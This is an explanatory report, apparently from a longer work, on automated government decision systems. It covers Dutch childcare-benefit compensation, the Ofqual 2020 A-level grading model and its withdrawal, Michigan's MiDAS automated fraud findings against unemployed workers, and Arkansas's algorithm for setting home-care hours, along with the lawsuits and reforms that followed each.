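The flat payment was meant to reach people quickly, before officials had worked out what each family had lost. Parents could then ask for a full assessment, and those with larger losses could claim additional damages. Officials had finished nearly all the assessments by the end of 2025, according to the government's progress report for the first half of 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026).

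Some of those assessments were too generous. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the paper this, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Each of these parents had received €30,000 or more, which comes to at least:

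20,000 × €30,000 = €600 million

In January 2021 the government set aside a little over €500 million for all the victims, then thought to number just over 20,000 families. The mistaken payments alone have exceeded that budget. Internal emails and memos seen by *NRC* show that senior officials and politicians ignored repeated warnings about these payments, and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry is not asking for the money back. Few ministers would have wanted to demand repayment again after the state had spent years demanding it from people who had done little wrong.

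The remaining delays mainly affect people claiming additional damages. They can use MijnHerstel, the ministry's online service, or SGH, a foundation started by Princess Laurentien that listens to parents' stories and works out the damage. Both apply the same principles. MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month and SGH takes about three times as long, but four out of five parents choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The ministry had hoped more would use its own service. Many parents may prefer to tell their story to someone outside the government, even if they have to wait.

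Claimants can wait 180 days before the foundation SGH starts on their claim, according to *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, a set of parliamentary questions (Moinat, 2026). SGH completes about 300 claims a month and would have to complete at least 675 for the government to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. At 675 a month, it could handle about 10,000 claims in the last 15 months before that deadline, but at its current pace the same number would take until the middle of 2029.

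Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is the junior minister who has to solve this. In September 2026 she set up a task force to speed up the work. The following month the cabinet sent parliament a bill to clarify the help that municipalities give to affected families. Enneking (2026), in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, reports that the bill would set out the steps and deadlines and give parents who have moved abroad the same terms as those in the Netherlands.

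A separate scheme for children has made much smaller payments. Three siblings who received €8,000, €8,000 and €6,000 under it sued the state for more. According to *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026), the tax authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother over eight years, and the family lost its home twice. The mother later got almost €200,000 back and had to spend all of it on debts.

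On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the state was liable to the children as well. The state had admitted liability to the mother but argued that this did not extend to her children. The court agreed that the rules on childcare benefit protect the parent who applies for it, but held that the state had breached a separate duty of care, because it could have foreseen that such large demands would ruin the family and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child required it to consider the children's interests. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the judges called the case exceptional and said the ruling did not establish liability to all affected children. They have yet to decide how much the state owes, which is difficult because other problems in the family may also have harmed the children.

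Social workers removed children from affected families. The government had promised to have all the children's files re-examined, but in September 2026 EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that this would not happen for the time being. The programme interviewed Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck, whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from a foster family.

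## England's 2020 exam grades: a model withdrawn in four days

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, did most of its work in the open, whereas officials in Australia and the Netherlands defended their systems for years and held back documents that undermined them. Ofqual consulted the public on the aims of its grading model, tested the model on past results and published more than 300 pages about it on 13 August 2020, the day students received their A-level grades. The government withdrew the model on 17 August, even though it had worked as its designers intended.

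Students in England usually take A levels at 18, two years after a set of exams called GCSEs. Universities offer places on condition that applicants get particular A-level grades, so an applicant who misses by one grade can lose their place.

### The instruction to hold grades steady

The government cancelled the summer's exams on 18 March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. Ofqual had advised holding them with students spaced apart or, failing that, postponing them. Calculating grades without exams was its third choice. Oldroyd (2025), in *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education*, dates the decision to between 11.48 am and 2.35 pm that day, but the department could find no document showing exactly how ministers reached it.

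Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, set the terms in a formal direction to Ofqual on 31 March. Students would receive grades based on their schools' judgement. Ofqual would make the grades consistent between schools and, as far as possible, keep their distribution similar to earlier years'. Ministers feared that a sudden rise in grades would devalue the 2020 results and be unfair to students from other years competing for the same places and jobs.

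Teachers tend to be optimistic, so holding grades steady meant lowering many of the grades they proposed. On 16 March the department's officials had warned that this "may lead to a high level of challenge". Ofqual had told ministers the same day that it would be "challenging, if not impossible" to adjust teachers' estimates fairly for every student.

### How the model turned rankings into grades

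For each subject, schools submitted a ranking of their students and the grade each student would most likely have achieved in the exam. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) cites research finding that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades. In earlier studies, about half of teachers' estimates were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low.

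If Ofqual had accepted the schools' grades, the share of A* grades, the highest, would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Teachers told Ofqual that they had generally predicted how a student would perform on a good day. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, explained the problem to MPs with an example (House of Commons Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2020). If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, all of them can reasonably consider themselves A students, but in a normal year about 200 would get a B. Without an exam, Ofqual had to find another way to decide which students would get the lower grade.

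It used a standardisation model, which fitted students' grades to their school's past results. For each subject in each school, the model calculated what share of the class should get a particular grade or higher:

P = (1 − r)c + r(c + q − p)

- P is the predicted share of this year's class.
- c is the share of the school's students who reached that grade in the subject in recent years (three years for A levels).
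- q is the share of this year's class who would reach it if they did as well as students nationally with similar GCSE results.
- p is the same prediction for the school's students in the earlier years.
- r is the share of students whose GCSE results the exam boards could find. The boards calculated it for this year's class and for the earlier students, and used the lower figure.

The formula starts with the school's record and adjusts it if this year's class has stronger or weaker GCSE results than earlier classes. If many GCSE results are missing, the adjustment is smaller.

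Suppose that 20% of a school's past students got an A or better in a subject. Going by GCSE results, the prediction is 30% for this year's class and 24% for earlier ones, and r is 0.8:

P = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × (20% + 30% − 24%) = 24.8%

In a class of 20, that comes to 4.96 students, so the top five in the ranking get an A or A*. This calculation does not use the teachers' proposed grades, so even if they had proposed nine such grades, the students ranked sixth to ninth get a B or lower. The exam boards then made a national adjustment that could change the grades of students close to a grade boundary.

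The model treated the bottom of the class the same way. In Ofqual's worked example, 4 of a school's 89 past students had failed, so the model failed the lowest-ranked of its 35 students in 2020, whatever grade the teachers had proposed. A student's own GCSE results counted only towards the prediction for the whole class, so an outstanding student could rank first and still miss an A* because nobody at the school had recently got one.

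### The exemption for small classes

A school's past results are a poor guide when only a few students take a subject, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades in small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the school's 2020 entries in the subject (a) and its total entries in the earlier years (b), which is 2ab ÷ (a + b). Below 5, students received their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the model blended teachers' grades with the formula's grades, and above 15 it used the formula alone. If a school entered the same number of students every year, classes of up to three received their teachers' grades and classes of ten or more were graded by the formula alone.

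Because teachers' grades were generous, students in small classes did better. In Latin, 72% of schools had so few students that teachers' grades stood in full, and the share of students with an A or A* was almost 20 percentage points above the national prediction. In maths, that was true of only 9% of schools, and the difference was 0.4 percentage points.

Ofqual knew that the exemption would favour private schools, which tend to have small classes and to teach more of the less popular subjects. It could have brought national results back down by lowering grades in larger classes, but chose to let them rise because lowering those grades would have penalised students for other people's generous grades.

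### The results of 13 August

The model lowered about 281,000 (39.1%) of the 718,276 A-level grades that schools had proposed and raised 2.2%. It lowered about 25,000 by two grades or more. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teachers' grades, but a one-grade difference mattered to many university applicants.

| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 | Change in percentage points |
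|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensives | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies (state schools outside local authority control) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

The private schools' gain attracted most of the criticism, but private schools and comprehensives both improved by about a tenth relative to their 2019 results. The colleges, which teach large classes and many students from poorer families, gained almost nothing.

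The education department published figures by social background on 14 August. Compared with teachers' grades, the model had cut the share of poorer students getting a C or above by 10.4 percentage points, and the share of better-off students by 8.3. Ofqual replied that the gap between rich and poor in the final grades was much the same as in earlier years. These statements can both be true because teachers had been more generous to poorer students around grade C, so the model's larger cut to their grades restored the usual gap.

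Ofqual had tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 results. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, the predictions were within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. This measure counted a B as accurate for a student who deserved an A. The MP Christian Wakeford pointed out that in some subjects the model got the exact grade right less than half the time. Ofqual compared the model's accuracy with how often ordinary markers arrive at the same grade as a senior examiner. But the test assumed that teachers' rankings were correct, so it left out one of the main sources of error in 2020.

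### Warnings before results day

When Ofqual consulted on its approach in April, 89% of respondents agreed with the aims of standardisation. According to Oldroyd, only 45% of the teachers' unions and representative groups did. In a written statement that September, Ofqual (2020) nevertheless said that all the teaching unions had supported the approach.

The Royal Statistical Society offered expert help that spring but could not accept Ofqual's conditions, which included a confidentiality agreement. Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's director of research, told MPs that one of Ofqual's ten outside advisers sat on the society's education policy group. This arrangement gave Ofqual some statistical advice, but it did not let independent statisticians criticise the model in public while it could still be changed.

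In July the Commons Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish the model for scrutiny. Ofqual described how it worked but withheld the formula and the definition of a small class until results day, because schools could have used them to work out students' grades early. That risk was real, but Ofqual could have published the formula without the data or tested it on invented schools.

Jon Coles, a former senior education official who runs a large group of schools, warned Williamson that the model would be seriously unfair to hundreds of thousands of young people. Coles told the Covid inquiry in October 2025 that Williamson had replied that Coles might be right but it was too late, the education magazine Tes reports. Williamson told the inquiry that he did not recall saying this, and blamed "groupthink" across the UK.

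By early August the department was worried about "outliers", strong students at schools with weak past results. Schools Week's *DfE knew scale of result downgrades before 2020 exams fiasco* quotes an email of 5 August in which a senior official sought reassurance from Ofqual about them. Labour's education spokesperson, Kate Green, wrote to Williamson the same day seeking assurances about the results, according to emails in the Department for Education's *John Dickens* (2021). On 7 August Ofqual briefed the prime minister's office about the outliers and the effect on small classes, including those in private schools. Williamson later said the problems became apparent to him over the weekend after results day. He may only then have grasped how serious they were, but the government already knew about them.

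Ofqual answered these warnings with the appeals process. It estimated that the model produced anomalous results in about 0.2% of cases, or roughly 1,400 grades at A level. Ofqual could not tell in advance which grades were wrong, so schools would have to appeal for affected students. Students themselves could appeal only on grounds such as bias or discrimination. Appeals might have worked for a few unusual cases, but they offered nothing to the much larger group who had lost one grade and had no exam paper to prove they deserved better.

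### From Scotland's reversal to England's

Scotland published its results on 4 August, after its exam body had lowered about a quarter of the grades teachers had submitted. Pupils in poor areas lost the most, and the outcry was immediate. On 11 August the Scottish government ordered the exam body to restore the teachers' grades.

England's results were two days away. Taylor later said that Ofqual had kept its own model because it was confident the model did not penalise poorer students. Williamson responded to events in Scotland by promising that students could appeal using their marks in mock exams, the practice tests that schools run. He announced this even though Ofqual had advised that it could not be sure of doing it lawfully, since schools ran mocks in different ways and many students had taken only part of one. According to EdCentral, Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary,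 told the Covid inquiry that she "could not believe" England had repeated Scotland's mistake a week later.

On Thursday 13 August, students received their grades, and many lost their university places. Schools began to compare results, and colleges reported that the model had lowered more than half of their students' grades.

On **Friday 14 August**, ministers defended the system and students began protesting in Westminster. Over the following days, many chanted an obscene slogan against the algorithm. Lawyers for students prepared claims for judicial review against Ofqual. Foxglove, a group that brings cases about technology, supported one claim, and another came from the campaign group Good Law Project.

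At about 3 pm on Saturday 15 August, Ofqual published its rules for mock exam appeals, which Taylor said it had agreed with Williamson's office. An appeal could not raise a grade above the one the school had originally proposed. This limit was meant to stop a school that had certified a B as the most likely grade from claiming that the student would have got an A. Williamson phoned that evening to say that the rules did not match government policy. Ofqual's board met at about 10 pm and withdrew them.

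The board also considered the likely outcome of mock appeals. Taylor told MPs that 85% to 90% of students would probably have ended up with their teachers' grades anyway, while a small number without suitable mock results would not. The appeals would also have taken time, and universities were already filling their places.

On Sunday 16 August, Ofqual and Williamson spoke several times. By then, Conservative MPs as well as the opposition were complaining publicly. Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests* describes a "war room" near Williamson's office where officials and advisers worked out how to carry out a U-turn. That evening Ofqual decided that teachers' grades were the only workable option.

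On Monday 17 August, Ofqual and the government announced that every student would receive the teachers' grade, or the model's grade if that was higher. This also applied to the GCSE results due that Thursday. Neither legal claim reached a court, so no judge decided whether the model was lawful.

The department and Ofqual later disagreed about who had made the decision. A department statement of 19 August implied that Ofqual had chosen teachers' grades and the department had agreed. Ofqual's chair gave a similar account of that choice, but pointed out that Williamson had decided to cancel exams, ordered the standardisation and insisted on appeals based on mock exam results. Ofqual also accepted that it could have refused the original direction.

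### A political choice, not a repair

The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm" later that month. An MP asked Ofqual in September when the algorithm had mutated, and Meadows replied that she did not believe it ever had. Nobody had found a coding error that explained the 39.1%. Of the grades teachers had given, 37.7% were A or A*, and ministers wanted a share close to the previous year's figure of about 25%. Any model that met this target would have had to take top grades away from tens of thousands of students, although a better one could have distributed the losses more sensibly.

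Ofqual argued that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. Taylor noted that Scotland had given teachers' grades more weight and faced the same anger. A Cabinet Office review of 24 August 2020, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), put more blame on the design. The review agreed that the decision to resist grade inflation had made a difficult summer likely, but said that the treatment of outliers, the advantage to private schools and some strange individual results had destroyed public confidence.

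One of those results was a D in maths and an A in further maths, a harder course that students take alongside it. The exemption for small classes is a likely explanation, since further maths classes are often small enough for teachers' grades to count, while the formula usually set the grades in maths. In 2019 only 0.2% of students taking both subjects got a higher grade in further maths, but under the model's 2020 grades 3.1% did. Results like these made the model look absurd even to people who accepted its aim.

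The reversal raised the share of A and A* grades by about 10 percentage points compared with the model's results. It also put some students at a disadvantage, because those whose teachers had been strict, or had kept their proposed grades close to the school's past results, now competed with students whose teachers had been generous. Ofqual had built the model partly to prevent this unfairness, which was harder to see because students weren't told if their teachers had been too cautious. Students also couldn't appeal just because they disagreed with their teachers' judgement. The MP David Simmonds told the September hearing that he was getting many more complaints about the U-turn than about the original results.

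Universities had already filled many places. Bournemouth University's *HE policy update 20th August 2020* (2020) quotes an early analysis by UCAS, the national admissions service. About 100,000 of the students whose grades went up were already at their first-choice university. About 60,000 were not, and about 15,000 students rejected by their first choice now met its conditions. The government lifted its limit on student numbers, but popular courses still ran short of space, and some universities asked applicants to wait a year. These deferrals left fewer places for the following year's applicants.

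The reversal did not help students without a school to vouch for them, including many who had studied at home or independently. Ofqual estimated that about 3,300 home-educated and independent candidates received an A-level grade, fewer than in a normal year. The others had to wait for autumn exams, after most university courses had started. The appeals process that Ofqual had considered essential to the model was never used, according to Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020).

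### Resignations and the statistics regulator's review

Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned on 25 August. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the education department's most senior official, would leave because the prime minister wanted new leadership there. Williamson, who had signed the direction and overruled Ofqual on mock appeals, stayed in office until September 2021.

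In March 2021 the Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official statistics, published its review of the models used across the UK. It found that the exam regulators had acted with integrity and that winning public confidence would always have been very difficult in the time available. But it criticised the idea that confidence depends mainly on technical quality or good publicity. It said that public bodies have to consider, from the moment they decide to use a model, whether people will accept it. By then the government had cancelled the 2021 exams too, and Williamson had promised to trust teachers rather than algorithms.

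## Michigan: automated fraud findings against unemployed workers

Many people in Michigan discovered that a computer had found them guilty of fraud only when the state took their tax refund, often more than a year after the finding. Michigan stopped these automated findings in August 2015, after 22 months, but no court approved compensation until January 2024.

The findings came from the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing with private contractors in 2011 and started using in October 2013. It cost US$47 million. The system identified fraud using a short decision tree, simple enough to follow on paper, rather than a machine-learning model.

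### From a discrepancy to a fraud finding

Judge Batchelder's dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2023 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, describes the process in most detail. An investigation began when a former employer disputed a claim, or when MiDAS compared a person's benefits with the wages employers had reported for each quarter. The software spread those wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, much as Robodebt later did with annual income. In Batchelder's example, a woman receives benefits in January and earns US$1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS counts this as US$100 in every week of the quarter, so her January benefits look improper.

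MiDAS then sent a questionnaire headed "Request for Information Relative to Possible Ineligibility or Disqualification". The first question was whether the person had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored the answer "no". The second was why the person had believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers.

| Response to the second question | What MiDAS concluded |
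|---|---|
| "I needed the money", or someone else had filed the claim or reported for me | Fraud |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |
| One of four misunderstandings, such as reporting pay after tax | Overpayment by mistake |
| "Other" | Nothing; the case left the automated process |

The questionnaire had no option for people to say that they had been eligible. According to a federal investigation, most of the fraud findings were made because people did not respond. Many were unlikely to respond because the software searched back six years and flagged people who had long since stopped claiming benefits. The agency posted questionnaires to online accounts they no longer checked, or mailed them to old addresses. Thousands of letters came back undelivered. The burden of proof was on the accused, who often did not know there was an accusation to disprove.

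Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days owed the benefits, a penalty of four times that amount and interest of 1% a month. On a four-year-old claim for US$400, the bill came to:

US$400 + US$1,600 penalty + US$1,232 interest = US$3,232

Most states charged a penalty of 10 to 15%. If people did not pay, MiDAS started the process of taking their wages and tax refunds. While preparing to file for bankruptcy, Patti Jo Cahoo learned from her credit report that she owed US$34,475.

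Appealing did not always stop the agency from collecting. Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for US$19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund. Three weeks after he sued, the agency declared its findings void, and it later returned the money. Batchelder writes that people arrived at appeal hearings without knowing the evidence against them, and that the agency removed judges from fraud cases after they objected to its private messages about the accused. She read the evidence in the claimants' favour, as the law required at that stage of the case, and no trial has tested it.

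The penalties brought the agency a lot of money. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that penalties and interest in one of its funds grew from just over US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million in 2016, and that state legislators had just taken US$10 million from the fund to help balance the budget. Batchelder attributes a US$152 million increase to the brief period of automated findings, but this is probably the same growth, in which case some of it would have come before MiDAS.

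### Switching off the automatic findings

Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director, turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. By then the agency also faced a federal lawsuit and a review by the US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programmes. The following month a federal official warned her that an automated system was not allowed to determine fraud. She replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan). In November the Department of Labor reported that the agency had broken federal law in six ways.

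The agency gave up the automatic fraud findings but kept using MiDAS. Batchelder's dissent mistakenly says that the agency later agreed in a settlement to stop using the system.

### What the 93% error rate measures

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, came from the agency's own review of 22,427 findings, as FOX 17 (2016) reported that December. Several court opinions mistakenly credit it to the state's Auditor General, who had published a similar figure in February 2016 that covered only people who had appealed. Judges upheld only 8% of those fraud findings, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). The other 92% included cases that the judges modified or sent back rather than overturned.

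The agency finished a larger review in August 2017 (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| Findings | Number | Share not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed findings in the Auditor General's report, February 2016 | Not given | 92% |
| First batch made by computer alone, December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All those made by computer alone and not appealed, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
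| Those a computer began and an investigator took over, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The 85% figure is the better estimate of the error rate for automated findings, because it covers all those that nobody had appealed. The rate was roughly half as high when investigators were involved, although they may have received different kinds of cases. Investigators still accused thousands of people of fraud without good reason.

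A "wrong" finding here means the person had not committed fraud, though they may still have owed money. The agency maintained that most people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. Even in those cases, the fraud finding multiplied the bill by five before interest. Without it, Cahoo would have owed at most about US$6,900.

The agency's claim is also hard to reconcile with its earlier results. In the batch it reviewed in early 2017, 72% of the reversals came from averaging wages over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). As under Robodebt, many of the people in those cases may have owed nothing.

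In all, the agency overturned 43,928 of 62,784 fraud findings, or 70%, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Nobody has published a count of the people wrongly accused. The commonly cited figure of 40,000 matches an early estimate of the number of people whose cases needed review, including people whose fraud findings were later upheld. The final review covered 49,910 people. If the reversals were spread evenly among them, about 35,000 were wrongly accused.

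Besides averaging, the software had a fault in importing data. The Detroit Free Press obtained records showing that the software often generated fraud accusations without all the information it needed (*Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, carried by Government Technology). In April 2016 the Auditor General reported that the agency gathered too little information before finding fraud and did not explain its accusations properly. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency left 89.1% of calls unanswered in two sampled weeks in 2014. The agency replied that many of these were repeat attempts, and that it had missed 48% of individual callers.

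### Pressure from the press and Congress

Starting in 2015, the television station FOX 17 ran a series on false accusations. Sander Levin, a US congressman from Michigan, told its reporters that they had helped uncover the problem. In spring 2016 he asked the governor, Rick Snyder, to have every fraud finding reviewed. The state answered that state law barred it from reopening cases more than a year old. Federal officials said this limit did not apply because Michigan had been breaking federal rules when it made the findings.

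An agency spokesman still insisted that "there's nothing wrong with the system" and blamed employers for inaccurate information, according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*. Levin had leverage over the state because federal money pays to run the programme. When the agency released its 93% figure that December, he demanded a review of the remaining cases, and the agency agreed in January 2017. By August it was refunding more than US$20.8 million.

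The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4982* (2016), which had support from both parties, required more notice and a fuller examination before a fraud finding. Associated Press (2017) reported that Snyder signed a ban on fraud findings without human review. State law set the fraud penalty, so only the legislature could reduce it. The penalty is now 100% of the overpayment for a first case and 150% for a second, according to Ballotpedia's *Unemployment insurance fraud in Michigan*. Moffett-Massey lost her post as director in January 2017 and moved to "special projects".

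### Zynda: new procedures

The first lawsuit, *Zynda*, began in federal court in April 2015. The plaintiffs included the United Auto Workers union, a Detroit legal centre and several people the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had wrongly accused of fraud. They settled in early 2017. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists the terms, which were procedural. The agency would send fraud findings by post as well as email, match wages to particular weeks and hold off collection while an appeal was pending. It already did much of this, and the settlement made it harder to stop, but people who wanted damages needed another case.

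### Bauserman: damages from the state

Bauserman sued the agency in state court in September 2015 on behalf of everyone in his position. He argued that it had taken people's property without the due process that Michigan's constitution guarantees, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard. The state disputed his right to sue, and the courts spent nearly seven years on two preliminary questions.

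The first was whether he had sued in time. People bringing such claims against Michigan have six months to act. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that Bauserman was too late, because it counted the six months from the notices accusing him of fraud. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court held that the harm occurs, and the six months begin, when the state takes the property. The agency had taken Bauserman's tax refund less than three months before he sued, so his claim survived. Another plaintiff, Karl Williams, had missed even this later deadline.

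The second question was whether a court could award money for a violation of the state constitution when no statute provided for it. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that it could. The majority reasoned that a right has no force without a remedy. It made exceptions where the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government and where another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. It found ordinary benefit appeals inadequate because the plaintiffs were challenging how the agency had used MiDAS, not asking for another decision on their benefits. Two of the three dissenters objected that only the legislature may create a right to damages. The third would have refused damages in this case under an older test that allowed them in some cases. The court assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true,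 so its ruling did not establish that the agency had violated anyone's rights.

The state settled within three months, after legislators set aside US$20 million. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), more than ten years after MiDAS went live. The agency had reversed most of the findings by 2017, so hardly any of that delay came from working out what had happened.

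Only about 3,000 people share the money, according to the University of Michigan's science and technology policy programme (STPP, 2024). The judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering at least everything their clients had lost, "given the limitations set forth by the (Michigan) Supreme Court". The six-month limit probably excluded most of the others. Someone whose wages the state had taken in 2014 might not have found a lawyer, or known there was a case to bring, until the news reports of 2016. People excluded by the limit could get refunds if the agency reversed the fraud findings against them, but no damages for a bankruptcy or a ruined credit record.

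### Cahoo: officials and contractors

Cahoo and others sued nineteen agency staff and three contractors in federal court in March 2017. An appeals court let the claim go ahead in 2019. But the trial judge, David Lawson, refused to let them represent everyone affected, because some people might have received notices and others might not. Only a handful of individual claims remained.

In 2021 Lawson ruled that a jury should decide whether Moffett-Massey and a senior lawyer at the agency, Stephen Geskey, were liable. The appeals court reversed this in June 2023. Officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Earlier rulings clearly barred the state from cutting off current benefits without a hearing. But the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits, and the state took their money months or years after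 giving them a chance to appeal. No earlier case clearly covered that situation. The majority found MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" but said its decision would have been the same if employees had done everything by hand.

The two sets of courts had agreed that the harm happened when the state took the money. This meant that Bauserman had sued in time, but it hurt Cahoo's case because the officials could point to the notices and appeals that came first. Batchelder thought the harm was complete as soon as MiDAS issued a fraud finding. Under that view, Cahoo could have gone to a jury, but Bauserman would have sued too late.

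Lawson's ruling also let the claims against two contractors proceed. FAST Enterprises, which configured the software, argued that a computer system is not a "person" who can violate rights. Lawson quoted the appeals court, which had already answered that "MiDAS did not create itself." FAST also said it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. But the company had agreed to help make the system comply with the law, and state law at the time required the agency's representatives to examine claims.

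The consulting firm CSG Government Solutions had helped write the specification, which called for automatic decisions when people did not reply. CSG also recommended averaging earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. But it had advised the agency to tell people plainly that the questionnaire was about fraud, and the agency ignored that advice. CSG and FAST argued that they could not be responsible for decisions they did not control. Lawson held that they could be responsible if the agency's unlawful decisions were a foreseeable result of their work.

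This would be a serious risk for companies that sell software to governments, but Lawson decided only that there was enough evidence for a jury. The claims against both firms were still pending in June 2023.

### Payments and the replacement system

The lawyers expected the *Bauserman* payments to go out before April 2024. In 2022 the agency's director, Julia Dale, announced that the state would spend US$78 million to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan. The state had not yet replaced it at the end of 2023, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

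By then the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was facing another class action, over benefits paid during the coronavirus pandemic. Claimants said it had collected repayments before deciding their appeals, much like the practice it had promised in 2017 to avoid for fraud findings. The agency settled, and in June 2024 it invited them to claim their money back, according to its *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024).

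## Arkansas: an algorithm that cut home care hours

Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours a week a paid aide would help a disabled or elderly person at home. People whose hours it cut lost help with washing, eating or getting out of bed, whereas the systems in Australia and Michigan created debts.

The state provides this care through ARChoices, a programme for more than 8,000 people who might otherwise need a nursing home. It is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, and the federal government pays 70% of the cost. Until the end of 2015, a nurse visited each person, asked questions and decided how many hours of care they would get. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm to set the hours, and the nurse only asked the questions.

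The state's Department of Human Services argued that nurses' decisions were open to favouritism, though recipients pointed out that it had no evidence of any. Another reason was that the federal Medicaid agency had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*.

### From questionnaire to tier

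The algorithm, called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), came from interRAI, a non-profit network of health researchers. According to *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas guide for people facing cuts, the nurse asked more than 280 questions and generally scored a person's ability to do everyday tasks from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent).

Only about 60 of the answers affected the hours. They covered diagnoses such as diabetes, treatments such as dialysis, symptoms such as fever, and how much help the person needed to eat, turn over in bed or use the toilet. The software ran these answers through a flowchart to place the person in one of 23 groups. Each group had a fixed number of hours a week, which the nurse could not change.

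For some people, scoring 3 (limited assistance) instead of 4 (extensive assistance) on one of a handful of questions meant losing dozens of hours of home care a month, according to Lecher's 2018 article in The Verge, *What Happens When An Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*.

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands. When she joined the state's home care programme in 2008, a nurse gave her the maximum of 56 hours of care a week. An aide got her up in the morning, came back at lunchtime and put her to bed in the evening. In 2016 an assessor typed her answers into a computer, which gave her 32 hours a week, although her condition had not improved. She had to choose between going to church and keeping the house clean.

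A department review in May 2016 found that the algorithm had cut the hours of 47% of recipients, or about 4,000 people. Officials said many others had gained hours but gave no figures for the size of the gains or cuts. Of the roughly 100 people who had gone to Legal Aid by 2017, most had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost 20% to 60% of them. People with large cuts were the most likely to seek a lawyer, so these figures don't show the typical loss.

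The flowchart ranked people by need, and the department chose the number of hours for each group. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who led the algorithm's development, said he had advised phasing in the changes and letting staff adjust the results. He told Lecher that Arkansas had ignored this advice and that its approach was "really stupid".

### What the lawyers found

Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, learned of the change from Bradley Ledgerwood, a city councillor with cerebral palsy whose mother had given up her job to care for him. In May 2016, Legal Aid sued in federal court on behalf of Ledgerwood and an elderly woman, Ethel Jacobs. The lawyers knew that a computer was involved but obtained the algorithm's logic only through the lawsuit.

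De Liban began collecting what he called "algorithmic absurdities". One assessor had recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. De Liban also said that catching pneumonia could reduce someone's hours by moving them to a different branch of the flowchart. Fries denied this.

At the trial that October, De Liban asked Fries to work out Jacobs's group from her assessment. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation, and promised to restore her hours.

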